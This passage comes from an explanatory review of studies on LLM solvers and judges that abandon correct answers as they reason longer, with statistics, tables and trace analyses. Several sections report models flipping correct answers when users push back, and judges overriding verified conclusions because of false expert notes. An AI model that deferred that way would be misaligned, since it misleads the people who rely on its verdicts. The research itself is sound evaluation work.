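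Each agent attempted each task only once per effort level, so these differences include ordinary variation between runs. Sun and colleagues therefore also examined DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks with four runs per effort level. They counted a task as solved if any of the four runs succeeded, and as lost if it was solved at one level but all four runs failed at the next level up. Every model still lost at least one task at each step. Sun and colleagues say these losses occurred at "rates comparable to chance" and don't claim that higher effort caused them.

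An agent can easily fail all four runs of a task that it sometimes solves. If it has a 20% chance of solving the task on each run, it has a 59% chance of solving it at least once in four runs and a 41% chance of failing every time. Even if effort makes no difference, the task has a 24% chance of counting as solved at the lower effort level and lost at the higher one.

Another DeepSWE result supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues compared two ways of giving an agent a second attempt after a failure. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.8% of tasks when it tried at low effort and then at extra-high effort, and 79.9% when both attempts were at extra-high effort. The other four models also did better with two attempts at the higher level, though this cost more. If low effort often solved tasks that high effort couldn't, mixing the two levels should have had an advantage.

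### Testing reversals in a judge study

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, can test whether the numbers of harmful and corrective reversals differ by more than chance would explain. It ignores items the judge got right both times or wrong both times. If reasoning has no net effect, each remaining item is equally likely to have changed in either direction. The *p*-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

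With 8 changes in one direction and none in the other, for example, the two-sided *p*-value is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. Sun and colleagues got exactly this result when they compared GPT-5.6 Sol's success in two versions of a software test. Applied to some of the counts discussed so far, the test gives:

| Comparison | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro judging proofs, default to high effort | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
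| Gemini 3.8 Flash judging health replies, default to high effort | 7 | 4 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent on Terminal-Bench, high to extra-high effort | 8 | 5 | 0.58 |
| Inkling solving GPQA questions, low to medium effort | 5 | 21 | 0.002 |

Only Inkling, an open-weight model that Sun and colleagues tested, shows a clear change, and it's an improvement. Neither judge count gives good evidence that reasoning lowered accuracy, but both are too small to rule it out. If a judge made 36 harmful and 30 corrective reversals in 1,000 items, for example, the *p*-value would be about 0.54. A study would need about 14,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

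McNemar's test can also miss real reversals. If reasoning makes 50 of the judge's correct verdicts wrong and corrects 50 others, the two effects cancel out and the test shows no difference. Detecting these reversals requires repeat runs at the same budget.

Suppose a judge with two possible verdicts judges an item correctly with probability *p* on the short budget and *q* on the long one. A short run and a long run disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two short runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two long runs with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the average of the two same-budget probabilities from the short-long probability leaves (*p* − *q*)². Averaged over all items, this measures how much the longer budget changes the judge's chances of being right, in either direction.

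Suppose a judge evaluates 1,000 items twice on a short budget and twice on a long one. The two short runs disagree on 40 items and the two long runs on 44, an average of 42. A short and a long run disagree on 66, so the longer budget accounts for the other 24. These could be 24 items that the judge always got right with one budget and always got wrong with the other, or 96 items on which its chance of being right moved by 50 percentage points. If the short and long runs had disagreed on only 42 items, there would be no sign that the longer budget changed anything. Luna's results look like that, since high effort changed about as many of its verdicts as a repeat did.

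Both methods need an adjustment when items are related, such as when a judge grades several solutions to the same problem. McNemar's test treats every item as independent, but Zhou and colleagues found that losses cluster in particular problems. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole problems instead of single items when calculating uncertainty.

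## What happens in the reasoning when a correct answer is given up?

Solvers usually give up a correct answer by openly doubting it and working out a different one. This happened in about two-thirds of 80 lost answers that one team read by hand. In most of the others, the solver made a mistake while trying a second method, and in a few the reasoning became repetitive. For judges, the only evidence is a few selected examples, and some judges that seem to abandon a correct verdict have instead failed to give any verdict.

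### Two accounts of judges

After comparing Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning, Zhang and colleagues examined individual judgments to see why reasoning sometimes hurt. In the failures they describe, reasoning brought irrelevant considerations into the evaluation. Their one printed example is a multiple-choice medical question from JudgeBench. The judge without reasoning correctly chose response B, which answered D. With reasoning, the judge objected that B hadn't fully explained why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one. It also decided that the question was mainly about the sense of vibration, which pointed to option I, and chose response A.

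The correct verdict in this example was weakly supported, though. In its short explanation, the judge treated D, G and I as all correct, and preferred B because it was more detailed and settled on one answer. The two verdicts also came from separate runs with some randomness, so neither trace shows the judge changing its verdict.

Irrelevant considerations can also mislead a judge that barely reasons. In another printed example, about how many times 7 divides 50!, the judge without reasoning chose the wrong response because its explanation was more detailed. With reasoning, the judge worked out the count (7 + 1 = 8) and chose correctly. The prompt may encourage such mistakes in both modes, because it lists depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider even when only one answer is right.

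Laddha and colleagues give a different account of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge that lost over ten points on GSM-Plus. They say its longer reasoning followed the student's plausible steps to a wrong verdict, even though the judge had the correct answer to compare with. They call this "reasoning sycophancy" but give no counts and quote no traces. Both accounts interpret selected cases, so they suggest how a judge can go wrong but not how often.

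### Eighty lost answers

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, followed individual problems as two solvers reasoned for longer. (They are not the team behind *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*.) Their main test used 60 problems from the AIME, an American school maths contest whose answers are whole numbers. They recorded each solver's answer at 32 token budgets, from 500 to 16,000. If a solver tried to finish early, the researchers added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When it reached the budget, they made it answer.

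They then read 80 randomly chosen cases in which DeepSeek-R1-32B had changed a correct answer to a wrong one:

| What happened in the trace | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The solver explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer | 54 | 67.5% |
| The solver tried another method and made a mistake in it | 16 | 20.0% |
| The output degraded, with no clear reason for the new answer | 10 | 12.5% |

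In the example of reconsideration, the solver had reached the correct answer to a counting problem, 220, by a standard argument within 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens, it had rechecked its work, flagged a possible overcount, reworked the boundary cases and lowered its answer to 198. In the example of a second method, the solver had already answered a number theory problem correctly, then tried the Chinese remainder theorem and made an arithmetic error. In a degraded trace, the solver restated the same equations without making progress and ended with a different answer.

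With only 80 cases, the true share of explicit reconsideration could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%. The added "Wait" may also have caused some of this reconsideration, since it prompts the solver to revisit what it has just written. To check this, Zhou and colleagues looked at 312 traces that ran past 8,000 tokens without any prompting. Beyond 10,000 tokens, these had 1.31 losses for every correction, compared with 1.42 in the forced traces. Solvers therefore seem to lose correct answers even without the added word.

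The same study reports that DeepSeek-R1-32B changed some correct answers to wrong ones and some wrong answers to correct ones. It gives counts for the AIME, but only the ratio of losses to corrections for GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions.

| Budget (tokens) | AIME, wrong to right | AIME, right to wrong | AIME accuracy | GPQA, losses per correction | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
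| 2,000 | 118 | 38 | 37.8% | 0.28 | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 87 | 52 | 46.5% | 0.51 | 48.2% |
| 6,000 | 67 | 58 | 50.2% | 0.74 | 52.5% |
| 8,000 | 43 | 61 | 53.8% | 0.93 | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 24 | 79 | 55.8% | 1.67 | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 11 | 83 | 54.9% | 2.84 | 53.1% |

The AIME counts don't fit the paper's description of them. Each row is described as the total number of changes from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the totals can't grow as the starting budget rises, but the losses do. The counts also conflict with the accuracy figures. From 8,000 tokens on, 18 more losses than corrections on 60 problems would lower accuracy by 30 points, yet it rose by 1.1. The GPQA figures are more consistent, because accuracy peaks at 10,000 tokens, about where losses begin to outnumber corrections. It seems safe to conclude that corrections dominate early and become rarer later, but not to estimate a loss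 rate from the AIME counts.

On MATH-500, losses began to outnumber corrections at about 2,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 8,000 for the hardest. The paper concludes that easier problems are more susceptible to overthinking. But the break-even condition could also explain the earlier crossover on easy problems, because a solver soon has few wrong answers left to correct.

### Finding the last correct answer in a trace

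In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) located more precisely where solvers lost correct answers. They split each trace into steps at its line breaks and forced an answer before the first step and after every step. They tested five solvers that reason about images and two that work only with text. For each trace that had a correct answer at some point but ended wrong, they found the last step at which the forced answer was correct. Whatever went wrong must be in the text after that step.

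They also simulated stopping each trace at its first correct answer. Some of their results:

| Solver and test | No reasoning | Full trace | Stopped at first correct answer | Had a correct answer but ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| R1-VL, MMStar (images) | 54.5% | 58.5% | 70.8% | 12.3% |
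| DualMind-VLM, AI2D (diagrams) | 82.9% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 3.9% |

The abstract reports a gain of up to 21% from stopping a trace at its first correct answer, though a few individual results are higher. A trace stopped this way counts as right whenever any forced answer was right, so the gain always equals the share of questions in the last column, apart from rounding, and isn't separate evidence of harm.

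Stopping this way rewards lucky guesses, as choosing the best cut in hindsight does. A solver that made five independent random guesses on a four-option question would be right at least once 76% of the time, and Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps. Luck can't explain everything, because random guesses are almost never right on AIME. Caldarella and colleagues also found that solvers lost the answer on 24% of the free-form questions they had got right at some point, compared with 11% of the multiple-choice ones. Guessing would produce the opposite pattern, but the two formats contain different questions, so the free-form ones may be harder.

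*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found a much lower rate, roughly 3%, probably in part because it checked each trace at far fewer points.

A solver's chance of still being correct fell to about 20% by roughly 100 steps after its first correct answer. That drop can't be typical, because R1-VL, for example, ended correctly on 83% of the MMStar questions it had answered correctly at some point. Few traces on the image tests run that long, and those that do probably come from questions the solver finds hard.

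A stopping rule that didn't use the answer key made things worse. It ended the trace once the forced answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. When that number was five, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of questions with a lost answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Apparently a wrong answer can persist for several steps before the solver returns to the right one, so the rule sometimes ended the trace before the solver recovered.

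To find out what went wrong, the researchers had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compare the last correct point with the full trace in 4,842 cases. It had to choose one of three causes:

- **Visual error:** the solver misread or invented something in the image. In one case, it correctly counted six missing bricks, then made a false observation about the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.
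- **Calculation error:** the solver made a numerical mistake. It changed a correct angle of 65° to 61° after an arithmetic slip.
- **Logical error:** the new answer didn't follow from the reasoning. Asked about a food web without gulls, the solver correctly answered that krill would decrease, then switched to herring, although its own explanation had herring increasing.

Calculation errors were not the most common cause for any combination of solver and test, and their share never exceeded 21%. Visual errors reached 74% in one combination and logical errors 71% in another. But the logical category includes any change of answer that the reasoning doesn't justify, and there was no separate category for degraded output. Some of these logical errors may therefore be the kind of breakdown that Zhou and colleagues counted separately.

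### Judges that never reach a verdict

A judge can also seem to abandon a correct verdict when it runs out of tokens or gives its verdict in a form the scoring program can't read. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, documented this in reasoning models that checked maths solutions. The judges had to check each solution step by step and finish with a boxed "yes" or "no". The solutions came from the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, and the table shows how often the judges gave no usable verdict on each part.

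| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.4% and 55.1% | 1.4% and 2.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.2% and 20.9% | 1.1% and 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.3% and 18.6% | 2.3% and 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 7.9% and 10.9% | 15.1% and 7.9% |

Some judges solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, so they gave their answer in the wrong form. Others repeated themselves endlessly or were still reasoning when they reached the token limit. Training on just 1,000 examples of good checking nearly eliminated these failures in the three smaller judges, so the failures aren't an unavoidable result of long reasoning.

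If a study scored every missing verdict as wrong, missing verdicts could easily make up most of its "harmful reversals." Before training, the 14-billion-parameter judge gave no usable verdict on 13% to 19% of solutions, while the Gemini judges lost about 3% of their correct verdicts. But missing verdicts can't explain the losses that Laddha and colleagues found in their best judges, whose verdicts were readable over 99.8% of the time.

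One printed trace shows a judge doubting a sound criticism without ever reaching the opposite verdict. The 14-billion-parameter judge was checking a solution about this infinite fraction:

*x* = 1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + 1/(1 + 2/(1 + …))))

The judge found a real mistake in step 6 and declared everything from there on flawed. Its algebra correctly gave *x* = √2, or about 1.414. A numerical check then gave 2.414, which is the value of the inner part, 1 + 2/*x*. Because of the mismatch, the judge doubted its algebra and derived the same equation again and again without resolving the discrepancy. In a table of early and final verdicts, this trace should count as missing, not as a harmful reversal.

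Khalifa and colleagues also made judges keep reasoning after they had finished by adding phrases such as "Let me double check". On 200 problems, an untrained judge became less accurate once it had used more than 16,000 tokens, whereas the trained version made better use of the extra reasoning. Accuracy could have fallen because the judge changed correct verdicts, because more verdicts were missing, or both.

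### Does the written reasoning explain the change?

A trace shows what the model wrote before its answer changed, but a passage that seems to explain the change may not have caused it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that establishing the cause would take controlled experiments.

One problem is that they read only traces that lost a correct answer, but traces that keep one often contain the same expressions of doubt. In an example from Khalifa and colleagues, a judge checks the claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves its surface area unchanged. It writes "Wait a minute, is this accurate?", works through the claim and correctly accepts it. A fair test would compare traces that lost a correct answer with an equal number in which the answer stayed correct or improved.

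Of the 312 long, unprompted traces, 71% contained a phrase such as "let me reconsider", and these were 12% less accurate than the others. Doubt tends to accompany hard problems, though, so difficulty could produce both the phrases and the errors. Among the warning signs that Zhou and colleagues tested, the number of times a solver changed its intermediate answer was the best single predictor of losing a correct answer, with a correlation of 0.78. But that is partly true by definition, since a solver can't lose a correct answer without changing it.

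*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* provides better evidence about causes, because the researchers planted the sentences expressing doubt. The solver nearly always recovered when it could continue, so a single expression of doubt seems unlikely to cause a lasting loss of the correct answer, at least in the small solver tested. The study's restarted traces also show that the explanation in any one trace describes only one of several ways the reasoning could have gone.

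The same method could test a judge's reasoning. A researcher would restart a trace many times from just before the suspicious passage, and the same number of times from just after it. If the judge reached the correct verdict equally often in both sets, the passage would not be the cause.

### Which patterns could affect a judge's verdict?

Explicit reconsideration could easily affect a judge with two possible verdicts, since rejecting one means choosing the other. Laddha and colleagues found some evidence for this when they told five judges to be strict. With 8,192 tokens to reason, Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell by 11.9 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 5.4. With 10 tokens, the same instruction lowered their accuracy by only 1.4 and 0.1 points. The other three judges' accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points with 8,192 tokens. The researchers think Phi-4-mini used the extra reasoning to second-guess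 correct answers.

A mistake in a second method would probably overturn correct verdicts mainly when the solution is correct. Suppose a judge without a reference answer checks the $66 coat solution, which is correct. If it recalculates the price and gets $68 by mistake, it will wrongly reject the solution. If the student had written $68 and the judge mistakenly got $70, it would still reject the solution, and its verdict would be right. Such mistakes would therefore make a judge look stricter when it reasons longer. Gemini 3.1 Pro did become slightly stricter on olympiad proofs when it reasoned more, although it had a reference solution.

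"Reasoning sycophancy" would have the opposite effect, because a judge that follows a student's plausible steps will accept wrong solutions. Studies could distinguish the two by reporting harmful reversals separately for correct and incorrect solutions.

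## How does this relate to the finding that models struggle to correct their own answers?

In 2023, researchers found that when models reviewed their own answers, they changed more correct answers to wrong ones than they fixed. Newer models often improve their answers this way, especially when an answer is easy to check. The older results are also a poor guide to how often judges abandon correct verdicts, because a judge that reasons longer usually isn't told to look for a mistake. But the models in that research did worse because they couldn't reliably tell which conclusions were wrong, and judges have the same weakness. Outside feedback can help, but judges sometimes accept false feedback over evidence they gathered themselves.

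### The 2023 experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer without new information. The models were all solvers. Each one answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again using that review. A second round repeated the review and revision.

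| Solver and test | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school maths) | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than to fix a wrong one. Its accuracy fell by 1.2 points, and together these figures imply that it lost between 1.6% and 17.5% of its initially correct answers.

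On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5 lost about half or more of its correct answers in the first round. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options often seem relevant and the request to find problems pushed the model towards another option.

More neutral requests helped a strong model but not a weak one. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo only to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a net loss of one correct answer. Llama-2 lost at least 20 points on GSM8K with every wording they tried.

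Earlier methods, such as Reflexion, reported large gains from self-correction on the same tests. But those experiments used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key this way, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. These gains depend on already knowing the correct answer, as does stopping a trace at its first correct answer.

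Another reported gain came from a weak initial prompt. The task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback stage made clear that the model had to include all of them. In the original experiment, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. With a clearer initial prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% on its first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction.

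### Challenging an answer without giving a reason

In *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

| Challenge | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
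|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| User disagrees and claims a PhD in linguistics | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
| User reports that a teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

The models were more likely to change wrong answers than correct ones, but not by enough to make up for the correct answers they lost. GPT-4, for example, changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its correct ones, a ratio of about 3. Since it started at 88.4% accuracy, it needed a ratio of at least 7.6 to keep its accuracy from falling.

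One of the tasks, SummEdits, resembles judging because the model decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. When challenged on this task, the models changed 48.1% of their correct answers and 50.7% of their wrong ones, so they were about equally likely to switch whether they were right or wrong. The challenge made GPT-4 more lenient, with about 95% of its changes going from "inconsistent" to "consistent", and Gemini-Pro stricter, with 78% of its changes going the other way.

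### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find errors and whether they can correct them. They used 2,186 reasoning traces that PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. GPT-4, the best of five models at finding errors, identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of traces.

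To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, the researchers told it where its first mistake was. It rewrote that step and completed the trace from there. Depending on the task, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers and lost 0% to 11% of its correct ones, some of which had relied on a faulty step. When the researchers chose the location at random, it corrected only 5% to 22% and lost 7% to 16%.

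Even knowing the correct location of an error doesn't guarantee that revision will improve accuracy overall. On a task about tracking shuffled objects, PaLM 2 corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers but made 6.7% of its correct ones wrong. At these rates, revision helps only if the model's initial accuracy is below about 87%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that a model starting at 99% would fall to 92.8%.

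GPT-4 acted as a judge when it looked for mistakes in PaLM 2's traces, either giving an immediate yes or no for each step or reasoning about the step first. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 65.3% to 90.7% on the shuffled objects task but lowered it from 67.7% to 10.3% on logical deduction. The logical deduction task had 300 traces, so at least 172 of the 203 verdicts that were correct without reasoning must have been wrong with it.

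That is a loss rate of at least 85%, far higher than in any of the judge studies described earlier. GPT-4 seems to have accepted most of the flawed traces, because it was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than it would have been if it had rejected them all. The prompt or the scoring may partly explain such a large drop, and GPT-4 is an old model. Still, the two tasks show that reasoning can greatly help a judge on one kind of item and harm it on another.

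### Better checks and training

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification*, replaced the open-ended review with a specific test. Their method, ProCo, hides one fact from the question, assumes the model's answer is right, and asks the model to work out the hidden fact. For the coat problem, ProCo could hide the $80 price and ask what original price leads to $66 after 25% off and 10% tax. If the model calculates $80, it keeps its answer. Otherwise, it tries the original question again with a hint that $66 is probably wrong. ProCo can repeat this process up to three times.

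On GSM8K, ProCo raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 78.6% to 87.1%, whereas the older review method lowered it to 75.1%. ProCo changed 2.5% of answers from right to wrong and 8.2% from wrong to right, compared with 9.1% and 7.6% for the older method. Its advantage therefore came mainly from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The percentages of changed answers are approximate, since they imply smaller changes in accuracy than the paper reports.

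Wu and colleagues also report gains for GPT-4, but the comparison may not be fair. Their GPT-4 scores without ProCo are identical to those that Huang and colleagues published for an earlier version of the model.

ProCo can also miss an error if the model makes the same mistake in the check. A model that treats 25% off and 10% tax as 15% off will calculate that an $80 item costs $68. Working backwards with the same shortcut, it gets $68 ÷ 0.85 = $80, so the wrong answer passes. A judge could apply this test to a student's answer, but it would miss the error if it made the same mistake as the student.

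Training can also reduce losses. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition maths problems and then correct any error in its solution. They first tried training it to imitate examples. The figures below for lost and repaired answers are shares of all problems.

| Training examples | First answer | Second answer | Lost | Repaired |
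|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus correct answers it kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| The same, plus correct answers it kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

The model that learned only from successful corrections lost even more correct answers, because it had seen no examples of leaving a correct answer alone. In the last row, the model stopped correcting altogether.

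Kumar and colleagues then developed SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The first stage trains the second answer while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. The next stage trains both answers and gives a bonus when the second improves on the first. SCoRe reduced lost answers from 15.8% to 1.4% of all problems and raised repaired answers from 4.6% to 5.8%.

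With SCoRe, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on the second attempt instead of falling by 11.2, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, so the model mainly learned to leave correct answers alone.

### What newer models do

The claim that models can't correct their own reasoning is no longer true in general. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five more recent solvers and found that, on average, revision improved results on every benchmark. The table gives loss and repair rates calculated from their counts for two of the benchmarks. In SAT problems, the solver must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions, and the researchers used only the multiple-choice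 ones.

| Solver | SAT, loss rate | SAT, repair rate | HLE, loss rate | HLE, repair rate | HLE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6% | 50% | 63% | 10% | 9.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 74% | 77% | 12% | 11.0% to 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1% | 68% | 63% | 17% | 13.5% to 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1% | 58% | 52% | 19% | 16.5% to 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 0% | 100% | 27% | 16% | 34.2% to 35.4% |

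On SAT, the solvers rarely lost a correct answer. On HLE, four of the five lost more than half of their correct answers and still became more accurate, because they started with so few. Many of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Gemini Pro gained only about a point on HLE because it started at 34%, and at these rates of losing and gaining correct answers, a solver that started at about 37% would not improve.

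Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it is to check answers in each part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Revision tended to help more on parts where answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). However, the study didn't compare revision with a second independent attempt, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

Huang and colleagues found that debate between copies of GPT-3.5 was less accurate on GSM8K problems than a majority vote over the same number of responses. Three copies debating over two rounds used nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

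In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested three small reasoning models on AIME contest problems. Each model tried the problems both in one long run and by answering, giving itself feedback and revising, with the same total number of reasoning tokens for each method. The abstract recommends self-reflection over simply reasoning longer, but the single run did better in 14 of the paper's 18 comparisons and tied in two. Each problem is worth 3.3 or 6.7 percentage points, so no single comparison means much, but the overall pattern suggests that a separate review is a worse use of tokens than continuing the original reasoning.

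### From solvers to judges

A self-correction experiment differs from a judge's extra reasoning in four main ways:

| | Self-correction experiment | Judge reasoning longer |
|---|---|---|
| When the model reconsiders | In a new turn, after a finished answer | Usually within one trace |
| What prompts it to reconsider | A request that often implies an error | Usually nothing |
| Possible answers | Often many | Often two |
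| Whose work it checks | Its own | Another model's |

The first two differences suggest that self-correction experiments overstate the losses from longer reasoning. A model asked to review its answer has to finish with a new one, whereas a model that is still reasoning can raise a doubt and then settle it. When Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into a solver's trace, the solver nearly always recovered if it could keep reasoning. The wording of the request also matters, since changing it raised the share of correct answers lost from 21% to 54%.

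When there are only two possible verdicts, a judge that doubts its verdict has only one alternative, so it is more likely both to abandon correct verdicts and to fix wrong ones. A judge that switched at random would change correct and wrong verdicts at the same rate, so it would become less accurate whenever it started above 50%.

The difference in whose work the model checks is less clear-cut, because a judge checks another model's work but also checks its own reasoning when it reconsiders a verdict. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of self-correction to models' inability to judge their own reasoning. Evidence that models struggle to find errors applies directly to judges, since checking reasoning is their task. It's unclear whether models find it harder to check their own reasoning than another model's. PaLM 2 was much worse than GPT-4 at finding errors in PaLM 2's reasoning traces,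 but so was GPT-3.5, which hadn't written them.

The break-even condition applies unchanged to judges, and their revisions also need to be compared with a vote that uses the same amount of compute. Given the SummEdits results, instructions that imply an error will probably harm judges too. Researchers still need to measure judges' loss rates separately and test whether training like SCoRe's would reduce harmful reversals.

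Researchers also need to test whether judges benefit when answers are easy to check. Solvers rarely abandoned correct answers to SAT problems, but many of the small judges in the SLMJury study became less accurate in maths when they reasoned, even though they only had to compare an answer with a key.

### Outside feedback for a judge

A judge can get outside feedback from a reference answer, from the results of running code, from other tools, or from another model. A reference answer is usually the most direct, but it doesn't stop an instruction from changing the judge's standards. The strict instruction that sharply lowered the accuracy of two of Laddha and colleagues' judges did so even though they had the correct answer. The researchers also tried a lenient instruction:

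| Judge and budget | No instruction | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, 10 tokens | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% |
| Phi-4-mini, 8,192 tokens | 87.61% | 75.70% | 86.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 10 tokens | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,192 tokens | 83.70% | 78.34% | 81.26% |
| Qwen3-14B, 8,192 tokens | 87.93% | 87.75% | 88.01% |

At the long budget, the strict instruction made Phi-4-mini lose at least 7,700 verdicts that it had got right without the instruction. Laddha and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives an instruction more chances to steer a judge. That fits the results for the strict instruction, but the lenient one did far more damage to Llama-3.1-8B at the short budget than at the long one. Neither instruction had much effect on Qwen3-14B.

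Feedback from other judges didn't help. In Laddha and colleagues' debates, three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticized each other's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

| Debate | Accuracy | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04% | 87.81% |
| Three copies of Phi-4-mini | 86.92% | 87.61% |
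| Best group of different models | 84.52% | 87.81% |

The researchers think a confident wrong verdict can spread to a judge that was right, because a two-way verdict gives the judges little of substance to discuss. Voting without discussion didn't help much either. The best three-judge panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

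### False labels and expert notes

Misleading claims can sway a judge even when it has tools that should give it firmer evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files while evaluating AI agents' work. Each judge evaluated every item three times, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers then repeated the process with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This false note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and test set.

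In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and that the work met the other requirements, but deferred to the expert and failed the agent. A panel of three models classified 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful changes and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's as cases like this, where the judge reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. These are the clearest counts of judges abandoning a correct conclusion within a single trace, although here the false note prompted them to.

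In other cases, the judge didn't investigate enough. One agent was supposed to analyze a database of about 300,000 employees but instead created and analyzed its own table of 12. Without a note, the judge queried the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. When told in a note that the work was complete, it never queried them and rated the work 95% complete.

The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, while the two open-weight judges did so less often. Difficult items may lead to both longer investigations and changed verdicts, so this doesn't show that investigating caused the changes.

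The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was true whenever the judge had been wrong. Sonnet accepted 30% of true notes and 18% of false ones, so it distinguished good feedback from bad only weakly. The most effective countermeasure, a one-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews, reduced these rates to 12% and 5%.

Brown and colleagues stress that the warning removed many helpful changes, but an accurate judge would still benefit from it. A judge that was right 80% of the time and received a contradicting note on every item would fall to 71.6% accuracy without the warning and 78.4% with it.

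Labels can have a similar effect. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small judges compare pairs of summaries with labels that misstated whether a language model or an older program had written each one. When shown the true labels, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. They changed only 5% to 22% if they had first written notes with quotations for each summary and scored the summaries from those notes alone.

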